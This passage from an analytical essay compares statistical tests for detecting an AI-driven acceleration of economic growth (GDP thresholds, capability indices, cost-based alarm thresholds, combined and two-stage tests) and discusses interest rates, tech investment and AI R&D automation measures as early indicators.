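A different smooth curve would give much less warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could improve gradually but have no major effect on the economy until it is almost transformative. In Christiano's model where AI output triples every year, the same CUSUM raises an alarm when AI output reaches about 11% of human output. The one-year doubling begins two years after the alarm. Allowing for publication, this leaves about 17 months of warning, compared with roughly 16 years under hyperbolic growth.

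### An abrupt change

Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles on 1 January, and growth in world output jumps from 3% to 100% a year on 1 July. The jump in output is now the event to warn of.

Annual growth for that year is about 13%, because output was on its old trend until July. This is far enough above 3% that one annual figure is enough to detect the acceleration, but that figure may not come out until the following July or August, when output has already doubled. Quarterly figures from large countries would show the jump within about four months, which is still too late for a warning.

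Christiano's rule again misclassifies a sudden jump as a slow takeoff. Output grows by 13% in the first year, 87% in the second and 100% in the third, so it completes a four-year doubling a year before its first one-year doubling.

By the slope formula, a capability index could show the doubled pace after 3.5 months, which is 2.5 months before output jumps. Outsiders who have to wait for release and testing find out after 7.5 months, when output has already jumped.

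In the table, lead times in the smooth scenario and GDP delays in the abrupt scenario allow seven months for GDP publication. In the abrupt scenario, the delay for GDP starts at the jump in output, and the delay for the capability index starts at the speed-up in AI progress.

| Test | Delay, smooth | Lead time, smooth | Delay, abrupt | Lead time, abrupt | False alarms | Meaning if it finds nothing |
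|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth above its old average | 15 years | 16 years | 13 months | None | 5% per test | Growth has risen little so far, or AI hasn't affected output yet |
| A 4-year doubling before a 1-year doubling | 30 years | 9 months | 25 months, with the wrong verdict | None | Almost never | Very little: takeoff could be a year away |
| Growth of 30% a year | 30–31 years | 9 months or none | 25 months | None | Almost never | Very little |
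| AI capability improving twice as fast | At least 17 years | At most 15 years | 3.5–7.5 months | 2.5 months or none | 5–38% per test | The pace probably hasn't doubled on the skills tested |
| Time between two levels of AI (Bostrom, Davidson) | Until AI reaches the second level | None | Until AI reaches the second level | None | Unknown | AI is below the second level, or the judges are wrong about where it is |

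Cotra's tenfold growth threshold is similar to the 30% rule if an observer applies it to actual output. Chance variation would almost never trigger either one. If growth averages 3% with noise of 1.5 points, a four-year doubling is 19 standard deviations above normal. But both thresholds are reliable because they are met only once the change is obvious, and neither gives enough notice to prepare.

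The best definition therefore depends on which scenario one fears. A test of average growth suits a smooth acceleration that reaches the economy early, but only a capability measure might warn of an abrupt one. Every definition based on GDP would fail if, as Yudkowsky expects, output stays on trend until the end.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A 5% false alarm rate is a convention. The right rate depends on the cost of each error and on how likely the change was to begin with. Let R be the cost of missing a real acceleration divided by the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the acceleration is real satisfies

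p > 1 / (1 + R).

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the observer should act at any probability above 10%.

The rule that Ho and colleagues tested had an average false alarm rate of 38%. If it detects 90% of real doublings and the prior probability of a doubling is 10%, then out of 1,000 cases it raises an alarm in 90 of the 100 real doublings and in 342 of the other 900 cases. The probability of a real doubling is therefore 21% after an alarm (90 of 432) and 1.8% when there is no alarm (10 of 568).

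This rule is much better at ruling out an acceleration than at confirming one. An alarm roughly doubles the probability of an acceleration, while the absence of an alarm cuts it to less than a fifth of its previous value. The result changes the decision only if the observer's threshold for acting is a probability between 1.8% and 21%, which means R is between about 4 and 56. If R is higher, the observer should act even without an alarm, and if R is lower, an alarm isn't enough to justify acting.

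An observer who can move the threshold should raise an alarm when the data are at least

(1 − prior) / (prior × R)

times as likely under an acceleration as without one. The next table applies this to the capability index 3.5 months after a possible doubling, again with a prior of 10%:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best false alarm rate | Power | Probability that an alarm is right |
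|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 5% | 79% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% | 47% |
| 30 | 22% | 96% | 32% |

The conventional 5% is therefore about right if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is thirty times as bad should accept that two-thirds of alarms will be false.

The prior affects the threshold as much as the losses assigned to errors do. Lowering the prior from 10% to 1% has the same effect on the threshold as dividing the loss from a miss by eleven. As with Shiryaev's rule, two people can therefore agree on the data and still disagree about whether to raise an alarm, so they should state their priors in advance.

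### Combining indicators

Several indicators can shorten the delay, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If k indicators are equally informative and every pair has a correlation of c between their errors, their average is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent indicators. With a correlation of 0.5, three indicators are worth 1.5, twelve are worth 1.8, and no number is ever worth more than two. A single test that takes 14 years to detect a one-point rise in growth would take nine years with three such indicators. With three independent ones it would take less than five.

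Ignoring the correlation between tests' errors makes their agreement look too convincing. Suppose two tests each have a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, and two alarms raise the probability of acceleration from 10% to 97%. If the correlation is 0.5, the joint false alarm rate is 1.2%, about five times as high, and two alarms raise the probability only to 86%. The agreement between capability measures on the acceleration of 2024 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, although nobody has measured how large the correlation is.

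Correlated errors can also help. If one series should respond to AI and another should not, subtracting the second removes the noise they share. When both are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has 40% of the variance of either series, which cuts the 14-year wait to about six years. An economist might compare industries that use AI heavily with industries that barely use it, although the comparison would fail once AI affected both.

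### A sensitive alarm, then a stricter check

Ho and colleagues suggest that methods from sequential testing might make their detector more reliable. One simple option is to keep the sensitive rule and follow every alarm with a stricter test on new data. If the first stage has a 38% false alarm rate and 90% power, and the second has 5% and 80%, the combined test has a false alarm rate of 1.9% and catches 72% of real doublings. A 10% prior probability of a doubling rises to 21% after the first alarm and 81% after the second.

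The second stage must use models released after the first alarm. A stricter test on the same scores would be subject to the same errors, so the two false alarm rates could not be multiplied to get the combined rate.

For a capability index, waiting for new models takes little time. By the slope formula, the first stage reaches 90% power after about 2.6 months and the second finishes at about four months, because the later models provide most of the evidence.

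The two-stage rule is no faster than a single test with the same overall error rates, which would need 3.7 months, but it lets some preparation begin at 2.6 months. The first alarm should trigger steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as testing models more often or giving outside evaluators access. Pausing a training run can wait for the second alarm. This follows from the cost rule, because a low-effort response has a high R and is worth starting at a low probability.

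The second stage can also include an investigation into the cause of the acceleration, which can't be determined from a slope. METR's investigation inside Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, so in the abrupt scenario a company that waited for an alarm before arranging an investigation would lose much of the available time. It would do better to agree on access beforehand.

### Interest rates as an early indicator

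Financial markets might give an earlier signal than output, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and lower saving raises rates. Share prices are a less clear guide, since fast growth might raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them.

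How large would the signal be? Suppose that investors see a probability p that, within n years, AI will either make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters or kill everyone. A bond that pays a dollar in n years is then worth a fraction p less, and its yearly yield rises by about

−ln(1 − p) / n.

A 10% probability adds 2.1 percentage points to a five-year real rate but 0.35 points to a thirty-year rate. Even a 50% probability adds only 2.3 points to the thirty-year rate.

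Real rates often move by that much for other reasons. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that the five-year real yield rose 0.66 points in one month in autumn 2026. Interest rates could therefore reveal a widespread belief in takeoff within five years, but a 10% chance spread over thirty years would be hard to detect. Halperin reaches a similar view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75% in March, the highest in more than twenty years but within historical norms. He infers that markets don't confidently expect 30% growth soon, but says that 5% growth would be hard to read from interest rates.

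Even the direction of the signal is uncertain. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields before and after 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. To test whether chance could explain the fall, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates drawn within each year. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was significant at the 5% level for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, but not for a window of 30.

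The fall in rates could mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or see less chance of an extreme outcome. But rates could also fall while growth speeds up, if AI enriches people who save most of their income, or improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. An observer waiting for rates to rise could therefore conclude that investors are ignoring AI when they are taking it more seriously.

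Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates for the United States have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI news. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. An observer can't isolate the effect of AI without knowing what else moved the rate.

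Explanations of this year's rise in yields show the same difficulty. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links higher real borrowing costs to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the US budget deficit. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), the bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and 70% of that fifth to expected productivity growth. On these figures, expectations of productivity growth, which the indicator is meant to measure, account for only about 14% of the rise.

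The dot-com boom shows the risk of false alarms. The ten-year real yield reached 4% during the boom, higher than the level of about 2.9% in October 2026. Productivity growth had risen too, but the speed-up faded after 2004 and no takeoff followed.

If rates stay low, either transformative AI is far away or markets badly underestimate how soon it will arrive, according to an earlier essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. In the second case, the indicator fails when a warning would be most valuable.

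### Investment and the automation of AI research

Company spending gives a stronger signal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of five large US technology firms. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. Detecting that change doesn't require a sophisticated test, and companies report their spending every quarter.

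Assuming that the firms expect at least to break even, Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must become to justify the spending. In their scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Long-term growth in their model averages about 7% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a point, because greater uncertainty encourages people to save. This is further evidence that interest rates are a weak signal of faster growth.

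But investment measures what firms believe, and they can all be wrong at once. Spending on telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s without leading to a takeoff. AI spending is on course to reach 2.4% in 2026, but one earlier boom is too little evidence to estimate a false alarm rate. Investment works best as a first-stage alarm, which current spending has already triggered.

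Measures of how far AI has automated AI research are closer to the cause of a possible takeoff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 such measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and recommend using them together. They consider tests of AI on research tasks a leading indicator, because a model can do well on them before a company relies on it for research. These tests can mislead, because real research has vaguer goals and takes longer than the test tasks, and models may have seen the answers in training.

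Other measures track what has already changed inside a company, such as how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and the share of the research budget spent on computing. Some of these could give false alarms. For example, if a company buys many more chips and keeps the same staff, that share rises even if AI does none of the research.

Estimates of compute efficiency, another of the 14, can be imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Twice the usual pace would be 36-fold a year, which is inside that range. Part of the error comes from a single uncertain estimate of how capability rises with computing power, and that part would cancel in a comparison of two periods. A test for acceleration would therefore be more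 precise than the range suggests, though nobody has shown by how much.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes several of these measures as lagging proxies and asks what value would indicate excessive risk, but doesn't set one. Without a threshold, none of the measures yet has a false alarm rate or a detection delay. Companies could start to fix this by publishing past figures from years when AI did little of the research, which would show how much each measure varies on its own. They would also have to report often, because in the abrupt scenario output jumps only six months after AI progress speeds up, and a company that reported twice a year could miss that whole interval.
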